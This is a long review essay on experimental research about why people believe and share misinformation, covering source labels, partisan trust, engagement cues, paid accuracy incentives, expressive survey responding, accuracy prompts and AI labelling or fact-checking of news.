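If people judge news by its publisher, making the publisher more visible should change their judgments. Dias, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Emphasizing publishers does not effectively reduce susceptibility to misinformation on social media*, tested this with 2,217 Americans and real headlines in the format of Facebook posts. In the first of two experiments, some participants saw the publisher's web domain in small grey text, as on Facebook at the time, some saw a bright banner with the publisher's logo, and some saw no publisher. Publisher information had no significant effect on how accurate participants thought the headlines were or on whether they said they would share them.

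Clayton, Davis and colleagues (2019) tested partisan trust more directly in *Partisan motivated reasoning and misinformation in the media*. In July 2017, while Republicans in Congress were trying to replace the Affordable Care Act, 3,932 Americans read a short article about the new bills attributed to CNN, Fox News or neither. In the true version, young adults could stay on their parents' health insurance until 26. In the false version, they would lose it at 18. Everyone then rated the accuracy of the false statement on a four-point scale.

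People who had read the false version were much more likely to believe the statement, whatever their party and whichever outlet's name they saw. The only significant effect of an outlet's name was that the Fox header made Democrats 0.2 points less receptive to the false version. Even in that case, Democrats did not differ significantly from Republicans.

Clayton and colleagues chose this provision because both parties' voters supported it, so that the content would not set off partisan reactions. But a report that Republican bills would abolish something popular is still bad news for Republicans, and a Democrat might find it more convincing from Fox than from CNN, which would have offset some of her distrust of Fox. Some participants may also have treated the question as a check on whether they had read the article, and reported what it said. The researchers cite evidence that this is uncommon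 in such surveys.

Other recent experiments also found weak effects of source identity. Arceneaux et al. (2025) found in *Popularity or partisanship* that neither teenagers nor adults thought tweets from news sources were more credible than other tweets. CIDOB (2025), a research centre in Barcelona, reports that content quality was the best predictor of a post's credibility, and that sharing the author's gender or national background had a small but consistent effect.

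### Why the experiments disagree

A source's name can change belief only if it gives readers information that the text does not. Suppose a reader thinks that 90% of stories from a reputable outlet and 10% of stories from a hoax site are true. She judges an unlabelled headline only by guessing which of the two published it. If outlandish wording makes her 95% sure that it came from the hoax site, she gives it a 14% chance of being true, and learning that she guessed right lowers this only to 10%. If the wording leaves her just 60% sure, learning that she guessed right lowers her estimate from 42% to 10%.

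Dias and colleagues used headlines that the named publishers had actually published, so the names probably added little to what readers could judge from the headlines. Vaccari, Chadwick and colleagues (2025), in *Credibility as a Double-Edged Sword*, point out that trust in the outlets in that study correlated strongly with how credible the headlines seemed. The name made a difference only when trust in the outlet conflicted with the credibility of the headline, as when a reputable outlet published something misleading. The finding therefore implies that displaying publishers more prominently on platforms will make little difference for most posts, but it does not show that readers ignore publishers.

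A trusted name should raise belief and a distrusted one should lower it, so an experiment that mixes the two may find no average effect of showing sources. This limits what we can learn from Pfänder and Altay's meta-analysis, which found no significant difference in general scepticism between studies that displayed sources and those that did not.

Readers also have to know something about an outlet before its name can inform their judgement. *When Do Sources Persuade?* describes an experiment that built a reputation for an invented outlet and then had people read opinion articles under its name. Trust in the outlet was still higher when measured up to ten days later. The extra trust made some articles on partisan topics more persuasive, but not those on a less politicised issue.

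The table compares the main effects in standard deviations.

| What the researchers varied | Effect on how believable the news seemed |
|---|---|
| Own-side or other-side outlet, real names (10,541 people) | 0.19 |
| Own-side or other-side outlet, real names (657 people) | 0.29 |
| Own-side or other-side outlet, invented names | 0.44 |
| Credible or discredited outlet, invented names | 1.55 |
| BBC News or no source | 0.18 |

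All the figures except the BBC one cover only misleading headlines. For comparison, Pfänder and Altay's results imply that a claim's political slant changes ratings by about 0.39, and the effect was larger in the experiments with strongly partisan headlines. So with real outlets, the source's politics seem to matter less than the claim's.

### Falsehoods under a reputable name

People can make a false story seem credible by putting a trusted outlet's name on it. In 2018, a video that appeared to show a BBC newsreader announcing a nuclear war between Russia and NATO spread on WhatsApp. A company had made it to test how its clients would react to a disaster, and the original carried a notice that it was fiction. The video spread again after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Other fakes are meant to deceive. In September 2024, the US government seized web domains that Russian agencies had used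 in Doppelganger, an operation that cloned the websites of Western news outlets, including the BBC.

Vaccari and colleagues tested the effect of such a name on 2,580 British WhatsApp users in May and June 2023. Each person saw one message about climate change or voter identification laws, in a true or a false version. The false climate message, for instance, predicted that a natural cycle of the sun would cool the Earth by 2°C this century, and the true one put the cooling at 0.1 to 0.2°C. Half of the messages carried the BBC News logo and a link. Participants rated their accuracy from 0 (definitely false) to 4 (definitely true):

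| | True message | False message |
|---|---|---|
| BBC News | 2.01 | 1.89 |
| No source | 1.84 | 1.65 |

The BBC's name raised belief in true and false messages by similar amounts, and a false message with the name seemed about as credible as a true message without it. In signal detection terms, the name lowered people's threshold for accepting a message but left their ability to tell true from false roughly unchanged. Vaccari and colleagues had expected the name to raise belief in false messages more, but found no significant difference. They also found no sign that the effect depended on participants' ideology.

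People who saw the BBC's name were less likely to say they would ask the sender for more information and more likely to say they would stay silent. Their willingness to forward the message did not differ significantly once the researchers corrected for testing several outcomes. All the effects were small, and the name explained about 1% or less of the differences between people. One reason may be that participants could hardly tell true messages from false ones and mostly chose answers near "not sure", even for messages with the BBC's name.

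A reader can believe a forged BBC story without over-trusting it. Suppose that 99% of genuine BBC stories are true and all forged ones are false. If one in 100 messages with the BBC's name is forged, a reader should be 98% confident that such a message is true. If one in five is forged, she should be only 79% confident. She therefore needs to know how common forgeries are where she gets her news. A BBC story forwarded on WhatsApp deserves less trust than one on the BBC's own website. Telling people to "check the source" will not protect them if they check only the logo, which a forger can copy.

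### When an outlet reports against its own side

A source can also be more believable when it reports something its side would rather not hear. Suppose a right-wing outlet has a 60% chance of reporting that a Democratic senator took a bribe if the claim is true, and a 20% chance if it is false. For a Republican senator, the chances are 30% and 2%. The likelihood ratio is 3 for the story about the Democrat and 15 for the story about the Republican, so the second story is much better evidence even though both come from the same slanted outlet. Clayton and colleagues cite an experiment by Adam Berinsky that fits this. Corrections of rumours about the Affordable Care Act worked best when they came from a Republican, who might have been expected to oppose the law.

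*How partisan loyalty affects our ability to spot false claims* (Petrova, 2026) describes two recent experiments by Diane Jackson and Jennifer Hoewe that had a different result. Participants chose a news outlet from a list that stated each one's political leaning, then read a randomly assigned liberal or conservative article on mask mandates or on teaching critical race theory. Every article contained false claims. Partisans tended to accept articles that matched the outlet's leaning. When an article did not match, they said they had thought harder about it, rated it as less accurate and disagreed with it more. The first experiment used students and the second a wider sample of adults, in which strong partisans showed the largest effects.

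The researchers argue that the mismatch surprised readers and made them examine the article more carefully, which helped them spot the falsehoods. The study's design can't establish this. Every article contained falsehoods, so readers may just have become more suspicious of everything. Most partisans presumably also chose an outlet from their own side, so an article that clashed with the outlet also clashed with their own views, and that alone could explain their doubts. The researchers also measured mental effort by asking whether the story was surprising given its source, which measures surprise more directly than effort. An experiment with both true and false articles, and with outlets assigned at random, would separate these explanations.

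Politicians can have a similar effect to outlets. In *Disentangling the effects of message content and message sharer*, Janssen and van Gog (2023) showed students misinformation that various politicians appeared to have shared. Right-leaning students agreed more with misinformation that suited their views when a left-wing politician had shared it, which would fit if they saw it as an opponent's admission. But students of all political leanings judged misinformation from that politician more accurate than misinformation from the others, so the politician's personal reputation may explain the result instead.

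### Likes, comments and other readers' verdicts

On social media, readers also see how many people liked or shared a story, but the size of these counts seems to have little effect on whether they believe it. In an experiment with 7,788 people, Traberg and colleagues found that misleading headlines were about as believable with many likes, shares and comments as with few. Both versions were less believable than headlines without counts, perhaps because the counts reminded participants that they were looking at social media. Arceneaux and colleagues also found no effect of popularity on credibility.

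Being told what other people believe can matter more. In another experiment, Traberg and colleagues told some of their 730 participants what percentage of earlier participants had judged each headline reliable. Participants who learned that most others had judged a headline reliable rated it 0.43 standard deviations more reliable than those who saw it without this information. Comments that only implied belief, such as a new mother's horror at a story about baby milk, had a clear effect only after the researchers excluded people who failed an attention check.

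Traberg and colleagues suggest that such cues work by changing how many people in the wider public seem to believe a story. Their own results only partly support this. People's estimate of how much of the public believed a headline fell by 17 percentage points when earlier participants had mostly rejected it, and rose by 12 points when earlier participants had mostly accepted it. Yet only acceptance significantly changed people's own belief. People may also have formed their own opinion of the headline first and assumed that others shared it.

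Sceptical comments lowered the perceived reliability of true headlines by 0.54 standard deviations but made no significant difference to misleading ones. A campaign that posts doubtful comments under accurate reports might therefore reduce trust in them without publishing any false news.

### Whether it is reasonable to trust fellow partisans

In *Sincere or Motivated? Partisan Bias in Advice-Taking* (2023), Yunhao Zhang and David Rand examined whether people who favour advice from fellow partisans really think it is better. They ran experiments that included payment for accuracy, and the results suggested that people sincerely believe it is. That belief could still be unwarranted, so the question remains whether people have good reason for it.

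The philosopher Regina Rini argued in *Fake News and Partisan Epistemology* (2017) that they sometimes do. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People learn most of what they know from the testimony of others, and they cannot check it all. When a friend shares a news story, she is usually giving a kind of testimony.
2. It is reasonable to give more credence to people whose judgment one has reason to think better.
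3. A person's party is evidence of her values.
4. Someone who holds certain values must think that people who share them tend to judge moral and political questions better. Otherwise she would have reason to doubt her own values.
5. Political news depends partly on such judgments, for example about which facts matter and what counts as a scandal.
6. It is therefore reasonable to give somewhat more credence to political testimony from fellow partisans than from others.

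Rini thinks that individually reasonable people can spread false news, and that it is up to institutions to fix the problem. For instance, platforms could track how often each user shares disputed stories and show that record to others.

Sharing a story may not be testimony at all. Rini herself stresses that the norms of sharing are unclear, since people can share something and later deny that they vouched for it. In the experiment by Gawronski and colleagues, participants shared false headlines almost as readily as true ones. If friends do the same, a friend's decision to share a story is hardly evidence that it is true, whichever party she supports.

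A more serious difficulty is that shared values are a better reason to trust someone's moral judgments than their factual claims. If Anna and her friend both care about honest government, Anna has a reason to trust her friend's view of whether a senator's conduct was disgraceful, but much less reason to trust her on whether he took a bribe. Rini's argument is strongest where values and facts are hard to separate, as in a claim that a politician is unfit for office, and weakest for false news, where the dispute is about a fact, such as whether the Pope endorsed Donald Trump.

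Shared values can make a friend's testimony weaker evidence than an opponent's. Suppose Anna's friend has a 50% chance of sharing a damaging story about the other party if it is true and a 25% chance if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 2. If a supporter of that party has a 10% chance of sharing it if it is true and a 1% chance if it is false, the ratio is 10, so Anna should learn far more from her opponent. Her friend is also likely to make the same mistakes as Anna, for the same reasons, so the friend's agreement adds little.

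Another objection is that Rini's argument works equally well for both parties, whose members would end up trusting different people and believing different things. Rini can accept this, because people with different evidence and values can reasonably disagree. But then the argument can defend the character of people who trust their own side without showing that their trust leads them to the truth. A friend's record of sharing accurate stories would be better evidence of reliability than the friend's party, so Rini's proposal to make such records visible fits her argument well.

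### AI as a source

Readers may now encounter AI as a story's author, fact-checker or editor. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports an experiment in which a representative sample of British adults saw a text and half were told that AI had generated it. Those who saw the label thought the text less accurate, though the label had few broader effects. Earlier experiments had given mixed results. The label describes how a text was produced, not whether it is true, so the lower rating is warranted only if AI-written texts of that kind are less accurate than others. Producers of disinformation also have little reason to label their texts as AI-generated.

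AI can also rate news written by others. In *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception* (Hoq, Facciani and Weninger, 2025), 1,000 participants each rated 21 political headlines. Some saw ChatGPT's rating of each headline as accurate, somewhat accurate, unverified or inaccurate. Others saw labels from Ground News, a company that classifies news by political slant, saw the same labels reversed, or saw no label.

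Despite the paper's title, the Ground News labels raised accuracy ratings slightly more than ChatGPT's assessments did. But people of different politics responded to ChatGPT in similar ways, while they discounted Ground News labels on headlines from the other side, and conservatives were less receptive to those labels overall. That would make AI an unusually useful source in a polarised country, but the comparison is uneven. ChatGPT assessed whether a headline was accurate, while Ground News labelled it as left or right, which invites a partisan response.

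Hoq and colleagues also found that participants' ratings closely followed ChatGPT's verdicts, but they do not appear to have assigned the verdicts at random. ChatGPT probably called the more plausible headlines accurate, and people would have rated those higher without its help. A better test would give different people opposite verdicts on the same headline.

If people follow AI verdicts, the benefit depends on how often the verdicts are right. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023) used 20 true and 20 false political headlines and found that AI fact-checks can make people worse at telling them apart. Models have improved greatly since then, so the finding illustrates the risk of trusting a fallible checker but is not an estimate of how often current ones mislead people.

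An AI editor can remove clues to a source's politics from the text. Feroz and Kunst (2026), in *Can AI Debias the News*, took ten opinion headlines from the liberal news channel MSNBC that conservatives had found especially untrustworthy in a pretest. They had OpenAI's o3-mini model replace emotive words with milder ones, such as "criticism" for "attack". The milder wording had no detectable effect on trust among 176 conservatives.

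In a second experiment, the model could rephrase whole sentences in a more conservative style. Conservatives now rated the headlines 0.37 points more trustworthy on a seven-point scale. Liberals also rated them 0.16 points higher. These results are consistent with the idea that readers infer a source's politics from how it frames an issue, and that single words don't give them enough information to do so.

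The rewording also changed what some headlines claimed. One original called an executive order by Trump "a license to discriminate", while the new version said only that people viewed it as permitting discrimination. A reader can consistently reject the first claim and accept the second, weaker one. When Feroz and Kunst asked other conservatives to compare the original and reworded headlines, 38% of their judgments were that a factual claim had changed. Some of the extra trust may therefore be a sensible response to more cautious claims, which a human editor could also have written.

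Feroz and Kunst also asked AI models to play the part of their participants. In the first experiment, all six models predicted that the milder words would increase trust, but they did not increase trust among real people. A newsroom that tested its rewording only on simulated readers would have wrongly concluded that it increased trust.

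## Whether people mean it when they say they believe false news

Most of the evidence on partisan trust comes from answers to researchers' questions, and people do not always mean what they say. Suppose a pollster asks a Republican whether a Democratic senator took a bribe, and she says yes. She may have read that he did and believe it. She may know nothing about the case and guess yes because she thinks Democratic politicians are often corrupt. Or she may know that a court cleared him and say yes anyway to show what she thinks of his party. Political scientists call this last kind of answer expressive responding. She might also post the story online without believing it, because it will please her friends.

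The guess is the hardest of these to classify. The respondent means it when she gives it, but she formed the belief only when asked, and might have answered differently if she had thought for longer. Researchers disagree about whether such guesses count as expressive responding, and in many of their experiments they cannot tell a hasty guess from a pretended belief.

### The inauguration photographs

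On the first full day of Donald Trump's presidency in January 2017, his press secretary, Sean Spicer, said that the inauguration had drawn the largest audience ever, although photographs showed otherwise. In *This is what Trump voters said when asked to compare his inauguration*, Schaffner and Luks (2017) used the dispute to test whether people give answers they know to be wrong. They showed Americans two unlabelled photographs, one of Trump's crowd and one of the visibly larger crowd at Barack Obama's inauguration in 2009, and asked which had more people.

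About 15% of Republicans chose the photograph of Trump's crowd, compared with 4% of Democrats. Answering correctly didn't require remembering a fact or trusting a source. In their article for the political science site Good Authority, the researchers argued that a wrong answer could therefore really only come from expressive responding.

The 11-percentage-point difference does not measure how common expressive responding is in general. A Republican who did not recognise the photographs could not know which answer favoured Trump, so the rate among those who did recognise them may have been higher. Some people may also have answered sincerely about the real crowds instead of the pictures, because they thought the photograph misrepresented Trump's crowd.

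Schaffner and Luks had not preregistered their hypothesis, so Ross and Levy (2023), in *Expressive responding in support of Donald Trump*, repeated the study more than two years after the inauguration. Republicans again chose the wrong photograph more often than Democrats, but by a smaller margin. PsyPost (2024) quotes their conclusion that some Republicans answered expressively.

Official records can also expose insincere answers. After Republican politicians attacked postal voting in 2020, Shino, Smith and Uribe asked registered voters in Florida how they usually voted. Many Republicans who, according to state records, usually voted by post said they usually voted in person. Some may have misremembered, but when people misremember in a way that fits their party's position, politics usually has something to do with it.

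### What payment can and cannot reveal

Most political claims are harder to check than a pair of photographs. For these, researchers mostly use accuracy incentives, which are payments for correct answers. Someone who knows the truth but gives her party's answer misses out on the payment. If many people have been answering this way, payment should shrink the gap between the parties' answers.

How much a loyal answer costs depends on how sure the person is. Suppose she gains a fixed stake for a correct answer and loses the same amount for a wrong one, and let p be the probability she gives to her party's answer. On average, choosing it over the alternative costs her

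2 × stake × (1 − 2p)

If someone stands to win or lose 10 cents on a question and gives her party's answer a 10% chance of being right, choosing it costs her 16 cents on average. With $1.50 at stake, it costs her $2.40. But if she thinks the chance is 50%, favouring her party costs her nothing at either stake. Payment therefore discourages people from giving their party's answer when they think it is wrong, but has hardly any effect when they are unsure.

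Paying people for correct answers may also shrink the partisan gap for reasons other than honesty. People may think harder and recall facts that do not suit their side, in which case their unpaid answers were careless guesses. They may also look up the answer, or say what they expect the researcher to count as correct. These effects make expressive responding look more common than it is. If the payment is too small to outweigh the pleasure of giving a loyal answer, expressive responding will instead be underestimated.

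Khanna and Sood (2018) found a way to distinguish pretence from careless guessing by mentioning the payment only after people had read the question. By then people had had a chance to form their biased guess, but they still had a reason to report it honestly. This works for only one question per person, because people then expect payment for the next one.

### Payment and well-known facts

Early experiments suggested that much of the disagreement between partisans was pretence. Bullock and colleagues (2015) asked Americans factual questions with partisan implications, such as how the economy had changed under a particular president. Small payments for correct answers reduced the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers by more than half. When the researchers also paid people for admitting they did not know, the gap fell by about 80%, which suggests that many partisans had been guessing.

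Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015), in *You Cannot be Serious*, asked two nationally representative samples about economic conditions, which supporters of the president's party tend to describe more favourably. Payments and on-screen appeals for accuracy each significantly reduced the gap between the parties' supporters. In these experiments and those of Bullock and colleagues, asking people to answer honestly or accurately worked about as well as paying them. This would make sense if many people had not taken the question as a request for facts. For example, a voter who has not been asked about the president may call the economy bad to express her disapproval of the president.

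In *Less Partisan but No More Competent*, Graham describes research with Omer Yair on a similar habit. People often call a political opinion a fact when they agree with it. When Graham and Yair let people first say whether they agreed with a statement, their answers about whether it was a fact or an opinion became less partisan but not much more accurate. Removing expressive answers can therefore reveal ignorance as well as knowledge.

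Later experiments with payments mostly found smaller effects. *The partisan divide in factual beliefs is not just insincere political cheerleading* (Dolan, 2020) describes a study in which Erik Peterson and Shanto Iyengar showed 2,700 people contested statements, such as the claim that millions of people had voted illegally in 2016. Before judging each statement, participants chose one of five articles to read: one from a left-leaning source, one from a right-leaning source, two from mainstream outlets and one from an expert source.

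Payment reduced the partisan gap in beliefs only slightly and had no effect on which articles people chose. Someone who privately thought her side's outlets were unreliable should have turned to the experts once money was at stake. Browser records from 855 participants also showed that their choices matched the slant of what they read in daily life.

Matthew Graham asked people about the future so that they could not look up the answers. In April and May 2025, more than 2,800 Americans predicted economic statistics that the government had not yet published, and some could earn $2 for a correct prediction. Republicans were more optimistic than Democrats by 0.44 standard deviations without payment and 0.38 with it, and the two gaps did not differ significantly (Dolan 2025, *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win*). Payment made people spend longer on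 the questions and search for information more often, so they had not ignored it, but the reasons they wrote down differed little between the paid and unpaid groups.

Graham says about 40% of published estimates in this field show no significant effect. Across 44 American studies that used payments or other methods to discourage expressive answers, the gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by about a quarter on average. Payments alone shrank it by about a third.

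### Payment and news headlines

In *Accuracy and social motivations shape judgements of (mis)information*, Steve Rathje and colleagues report four experiments with 3,364 Americans. Participants in the paid groups could earn up to $1 for correctly judging 16 headlines. Payment reduced partisan bias by about 30%, with bias measured as the number of headlines participants called true that suited their politics minus the number they called true that did not.

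Nearly all of the change came from true news. In the first experiment, the share of uncongenial true headlines that people accepted rose from 38% to 52%. Payment had no significant effect on belief in false headlines, congenial or uncongenial. Rathje and colleagues also analysed each headline separately and found that payment raised belief in all eight true ones and did not lower belief in any false one.

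Paying participants for accuracy made them more willing to accept true stories that suited the other side. It did not make them less willing to accept false stories that suited their own side, as it should have if they had been pretending to believe them. One possible reason is that true headlines often came from outlets people recognised, which gave participants a useful clue once they began to take the task seriously. The researchers tested this in their third experiment by removing the outlets' names. The effects of payment looked smaller without the names, but the experiment was too small to establish a difference.

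The payment was also a weak incentive. Participants needed 13 correct answers to earn 50 cents and 15 to earn the full dollar. Unpaid participants in the first experiment averaged 10.4. Many people had little chance of earning anything, which could explain why some false beliefs did not change. A larger and simpler payment would be a better test.

### Claims that people have not heard before

Stein, Keuschnigg and van de Rijt (2024), in *Partisan belief in new misinformation is resistant to accuracy incentives*, also used such a payment, but changed the kind of claim. They argued that earlier researchers had mostly asked about claims that had already circulated, or figures that were easy to find. Many people will have heard the truth about a famous claim, so paying them can get them to admit it. When a false story is new, nobody has checked it yet. Readers can only compare it with what they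 already believe, so paying them cannot get them to report knowledge they don't have.

The team took 20 findings about politics, society and science from academic journals, choosing ones that few people would know and that would please either liberals or conservatives. They summarised each finding in a tweet-length message, then altered half of the messages to contradict the research. In three studies, 1,344 liberal and conservative Americans judged the messages.

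In the first study, 350 participants from Mechanical Turk were to "share" each message they believed was true and "discard" the rest. Half received a flat fee of $1.50, while the other half also gained 10 cents for each correct answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. In the second study, with 402 participants from the survey platform Prolific, the stake rose to $1.50 per answer, so a correct answer left a participant $3 better off than a wrong one. The table shows how many messages participants accepted as true.

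| | Study 1, flat fee | Study 1, paid for accuracy | Study 2, flat fee | Study 2, paid for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congenial, true | 68.1% | 65.8% | 63.1% | 64.3% |
| Uncongenial, true | 40.0% | 46.5% | 33.0% | 38.6% |
| Congenial, false | 52.1% | 41.8% | 51.2% | 44.8% |
| Uncongenial, false | 26.2% | 25.2% | 20.0% | 22.5% |

Payment reduced the bias toward congenial messages by 33.5% in the first study and by 21.6% in the second, even though the stake was 15 times higher in the second. Most of the bias remained in both. Payment also made people less willing to accept congenial false claims, which it had not done in the headline experiments. Some of that drop may have come from the word "share", since unpaid participants could share a message they liked without having decided it was true.

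Stein and colleagues calculate that the remaining bias cost participants in the second study an average of $7.20, or 57% of their bonus. This seems to exaggerate what they could have gained by being more even-handed. The calculation compares their earnings with what they would have earned if they had judged every message as well as those where their politics favoured the right answer, which would have required much better discernment. By the signal detection formulas, if they had been no more discerning but had applied a single acceptance threshold to all messages, they would have earned only about 25 cents more.

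So unsure participants had little reason to treat both sides' claims alike, even when the stakes were high. The second study is good evidence that most participants were not hiding knowledge of the right answer, because hiding it would have cost them up to $3 each time, but it is weaker evidence that they were convinced of their answers.

The third study, with 592 participants, tested this by offering a safe choice. Calling a message false always paid nothing, whether or not it was false. Calling it true earned money if it was true and lost money if it was not, in amounts that varied between groups:

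| Group | Gain if true | Loss if false | Confidence needed to call it true | Fall in bias, true messages | Fall in bias, false messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraging | $1.50 | $0.50 | 25% | 27% | 36% |
| Neutral | $1.50 | $1.50 | 50% | 37% | 25% |
| Discouraging | $0.50 | $1.50 | 75% | 39% | 44% |

The confidence column shows how sure a participant had to be before she could expect to earn money by calling a message true. In the discouraging group, someone who only leaned towards her party's answer should have made the safe choice. Yet more than half of the bias remained in that group. Stein and colleagues conclude that many participants were confident in their mistaken beliefs.

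This conclusion assumes that participants understood the payments and acted on them. A person who ignored the amounts and called a message true whenever she thought it more likely true than false would produce much the same result without being confident, though both she and a confident participant would mean what they said. Asking participants directly how sure they were, and paying them for well-calibrated answers, would distinguish the two.

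Sincere belief may still come from motivated reasoning. Someone who has persuaded herself that a pleasant but false claim is true will report it honestly, even when being wrong loses her money. Thaler's participants did this when they trusted congenial messages too much despite earning more for accuracy. Payment experiments can show that people mean what they say, but not whether prior beliefs or wishes led them to believe it.

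### Whether paid participants say what researchers want to hear

A conservative who thinks that social scientists are liberal might give the answer she thinks they consider correct, take the money and keep her own opinion. Stein and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and point out that it would make the remaining bias a minimum, since participants' real beliefs would differ by more than their paid answers did. The objection therefore strengthens their main finding that much partisan belief is sincere. But it weakens the inference that the third of the bias which disappeared in the first study had been insincere, because participants may have stated their real beliefs when unpaid and hidden them to earn the money.

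The problem is at least as serious for headlines, because Rathje and colleagues told paid participants that non-partisan fact-checkers would determine the correct answers. In their fourth experiment, they tried to rule the problem out by including a group that received no money. They told this group that most people value accuracy, that sharing false content harms a person's reputation, and that participants would get feedback on their answers. This group accepted 44% of true headlines that went against their politics, compared with 35% in the control group and 49% in the paid group.

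The researchers argue that people in the unpaid group had no reason to misstate their beliefs, and that few participants admitted to doing so for money. But someone who expects feedback and has just read about reputation may still try to guess what the researchers consider accurate. The result makes it unlikely that the desire for money explains the whole effect, but it is weaker evidence against a wish to look good.

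The two explanations predict different behavior later. If payment made participants more honest or more careful, they should stand by their new answers when a different researcher asks again without offering money, or when they have to bet on the claim against someone from the other party. If they were only repeating what they thought fact-checkers believed, they should go back to their earlier answers.

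Some political scientists have called expressive responding good news for democracy, since people who knowingly give wrong answers in a survey can still act on the truth. Malka and Adelman (2022), in *Expressive Survey Responding*, reply that the evidence for insincere answers is limited and ambiguous. They also doubt that insincerity is harmless, because Trump supporters who insincerely said that the 2020 election was stolen would probably act on the same loyalty that led them to say so. That may be right about their behaviour, but whether they believe the claim still matters for fact-checking, which cannot correct people who already know the facts.

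### Sharing without believing

People can also share a story without believing it. In work by Gawronski and colleagues, participants shared false headlines almost as readily as true ones, although they were better at telling them apart when asked to. They may have knowingly shared false stories, or they may not have considered whether the stories were true.

In *Partisan attitudes and the motivation behind the spread of misleading information*, Kang, Park and colleagues (2025) tested whether partisans in South Korea knowingly share misleading claims that help their side. The country's conservative party supports nuclear power and its liberal party wants to reduce it. In 2021, the International Atomic Energy Agency published two projections for 2050, one in which nuclear power's share of electricity rose from 10% to 12% and one in which it fell to 6%. The researchers wrote two misleading statements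 about the government's plan to phase out nuclear power. One mentioned only the projected rise and concluded that the plan went against the global trend, while the other mentioned only the projected fall and concluded that the plan followed the trend.

In September 2022, they randomly showed one of the statements to each of 1,776 people, who rated how true it was and how likely they were to share it. Participants then learned about the missing projection and rated the statement again. All ratings ran from 0 to 100:

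| | Belief before | Belief after | Sharing before | Sharing after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement suited participant's party | 64.5 | 56.7 | 53.1 | 51.0 |
| Participant supported neither party | 55.1 | 48.9 | 37.4 | 38.4 |
| Statement went against participant's party | 46.1 | 46.8 | 41.9 | 43.7 |

Among people who initially believed the statement equally, those whose party it suited lowered their belief by about 3 points less than independents did. People who lowered their belief more also tended to become less willing to share the statement. Once Kang and colleagues adjusted for the change in belief, partisans were no more reluctant than independents to stop sharing a statement that suited their party. They concluded that partisanship spreads misleading information by making false beliefs harder to correct, and found no evidence that it leads people to share what they no longer believe.

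Their data don't fit that conclusion neatly. The correction lowered belief by 6 to 8 points among independents and people whose party the statement suited, but neither group became significantly less willing to share it. The gap between belief and sharing was therefore large, even if partisanship did not widen it after the correction. The analysis also took people's initial willingness to share as given, although partisanship may already have affected it. Before the correction, people whose party the statement went against were more willing to share it than independents, although they believed it less. Kang and colleagues suggest that partisans are simply more politically active, and some may have wanted to share the statement to criticise it.

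The statements were also one-sided rather than plainly false. A supporter of nuclear power could learn about the second projection and still think the first was worth mentioning. People may not treat a fabricated story the same way.

Other evidence suggests that social motives affect sharing directly. In their second experiment, Rathje and colleagues paid some participants to identify headlines that members of their own party would like. These participants were more willing than the control group to share congenial news, true or false (an average of 1.98 compared with 1.80 on the six-point scale). Dolan (2025), in *Conservatives share more false claims in polarized settings, research reveals*, reports research that traces much of the sharing in polarised settings to a desire for one's group to dominate. Someone with that aim has a reason to share a useful story even if she doesn't believe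 it.

### What reminders about accuracy change

If people share false stories because they are not thinking about accuracy, reminding them about it should make them share fewer. Gordon Pennycook, David Rand and others have tested such reminders, called accuracy prompts, which people see before they decide what to share. A typical prompt asks them to judge whether a single unrelated headline is true and gives them no information about the stories that follow.

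Pennycook and Rand (2022) pooled 20 of their group's experiments, with 26,863 participants. The prompts made people better at sharing true rather than false headlines, mostly by making them about 10% less willing to share false ones than the control group. For example, people who would have shared 30 of 100 false headlines would share about 27 after a prompt. In 2024, a team that included both Rand and critics of this approach pooled 21 experiments with 27,828 participants and again found that prompts improved sharing decisions.

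Stein and colleagues accept that drawing attention to accuracy can reduce the sharing of misinformation. But they expect incentives for good behaviour, such as holding users accountable for what they share, to have only a modest effect when people sincerely believe a false claim. Accuracy prompts may have a similar limit, because a reminder can only help people who would doubt the story if they thought about it. The small average effect of prompts fits this limit, but it could also mean that many participants noticed the prompt and did not care.

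People who try to judge news accurately may not take the same care when deciding what to share. In the four experiments by Rathje and colleagues, paying participants for accurate judgments improved the quality of the news they said they would share by only 0.10 standard deviations. In the second experiment, one group could earn money both for spotting headlines their party would like and for judging accuracy. This group was still more willing to share congenial news (an average of 2.02) than the control group was, so thinking about accuracy did not cancel the effect of thinking about their audience.

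## Who is more prone: reasoning ability, confidence, party and country

Reminders about accuracy can help only if careful thinking brings people closer to the truth, and researchers disagree about whether it does in politics. Dan Kahan and his colleagues argued that people who reason well use that skill to defend their own side. Gordon Pennycook and David Rand argued in *Lazy, not biased* (2019) that people believe false partisan news mainly because they don't stop to think about it.

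If Pennycook and Rand are right, careful thinkers should be better than other people at telling true news from false, whether or not it suits their side, and should show no more partisan bias. If Kahan is right, they should show the most partisan bias on issues that divide the parties, and their skill should help them least when the truth doesn't suit their side. Both could be partly right, since a person can be good at telling true news from false and still be heavily biased towards her own side.

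### The skin-cream and gun-control task

Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, showed 1,111 American adults the results of an invented study. For some participants it tested a cream for skin rashes, and for others a ban on carrying concealed handguns in public. *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* illustrates the problem with these figures:

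| | Crime increased | Crime decreased |
|---|---|---|
| Cities with gun control | 223 | 75 |
| Cities without gun control | 107 | 21 |

Crime rose in 75% of the cities with gun control (223 of 298) and in 84% of those without it (107 of 128), so these figures favour gun control. Many people instead notice that 223 is larger than 107, or larger than the 75 cities with gun control where crime fell, and conclude that gun control increases crime. Kahan and colleagues chose their numbers so that both shortcuts would give the wrong answer. They also swapped the column labels for some participants, which reversed the right answer.

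Participants also took a test of numeracy, the ability to reason with numbers. More numerate people interpreted the skin cream data much more accurately. With the gun data, numeracy helped when the right answer suited a participant's politics but not when it conflicted with them, so liberals and conservatives disagreed most when they were highly numerate. Kahan and colleagues concluded that numerate people use their skill selectively. For example, they may accept the answer a shortcut gives if they like it, and work out the proportions only if they don't.

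This can make sense for the individual. One voter's mistaken belief about guns hardly affects policy, but she can lose her friends' trust by holding a belief that offends them. Kahan and colleagues stressed that few facts become symbols of group loyalty. Americans do not divide by party, for example, over whether antibiotics treat bacterial infections.

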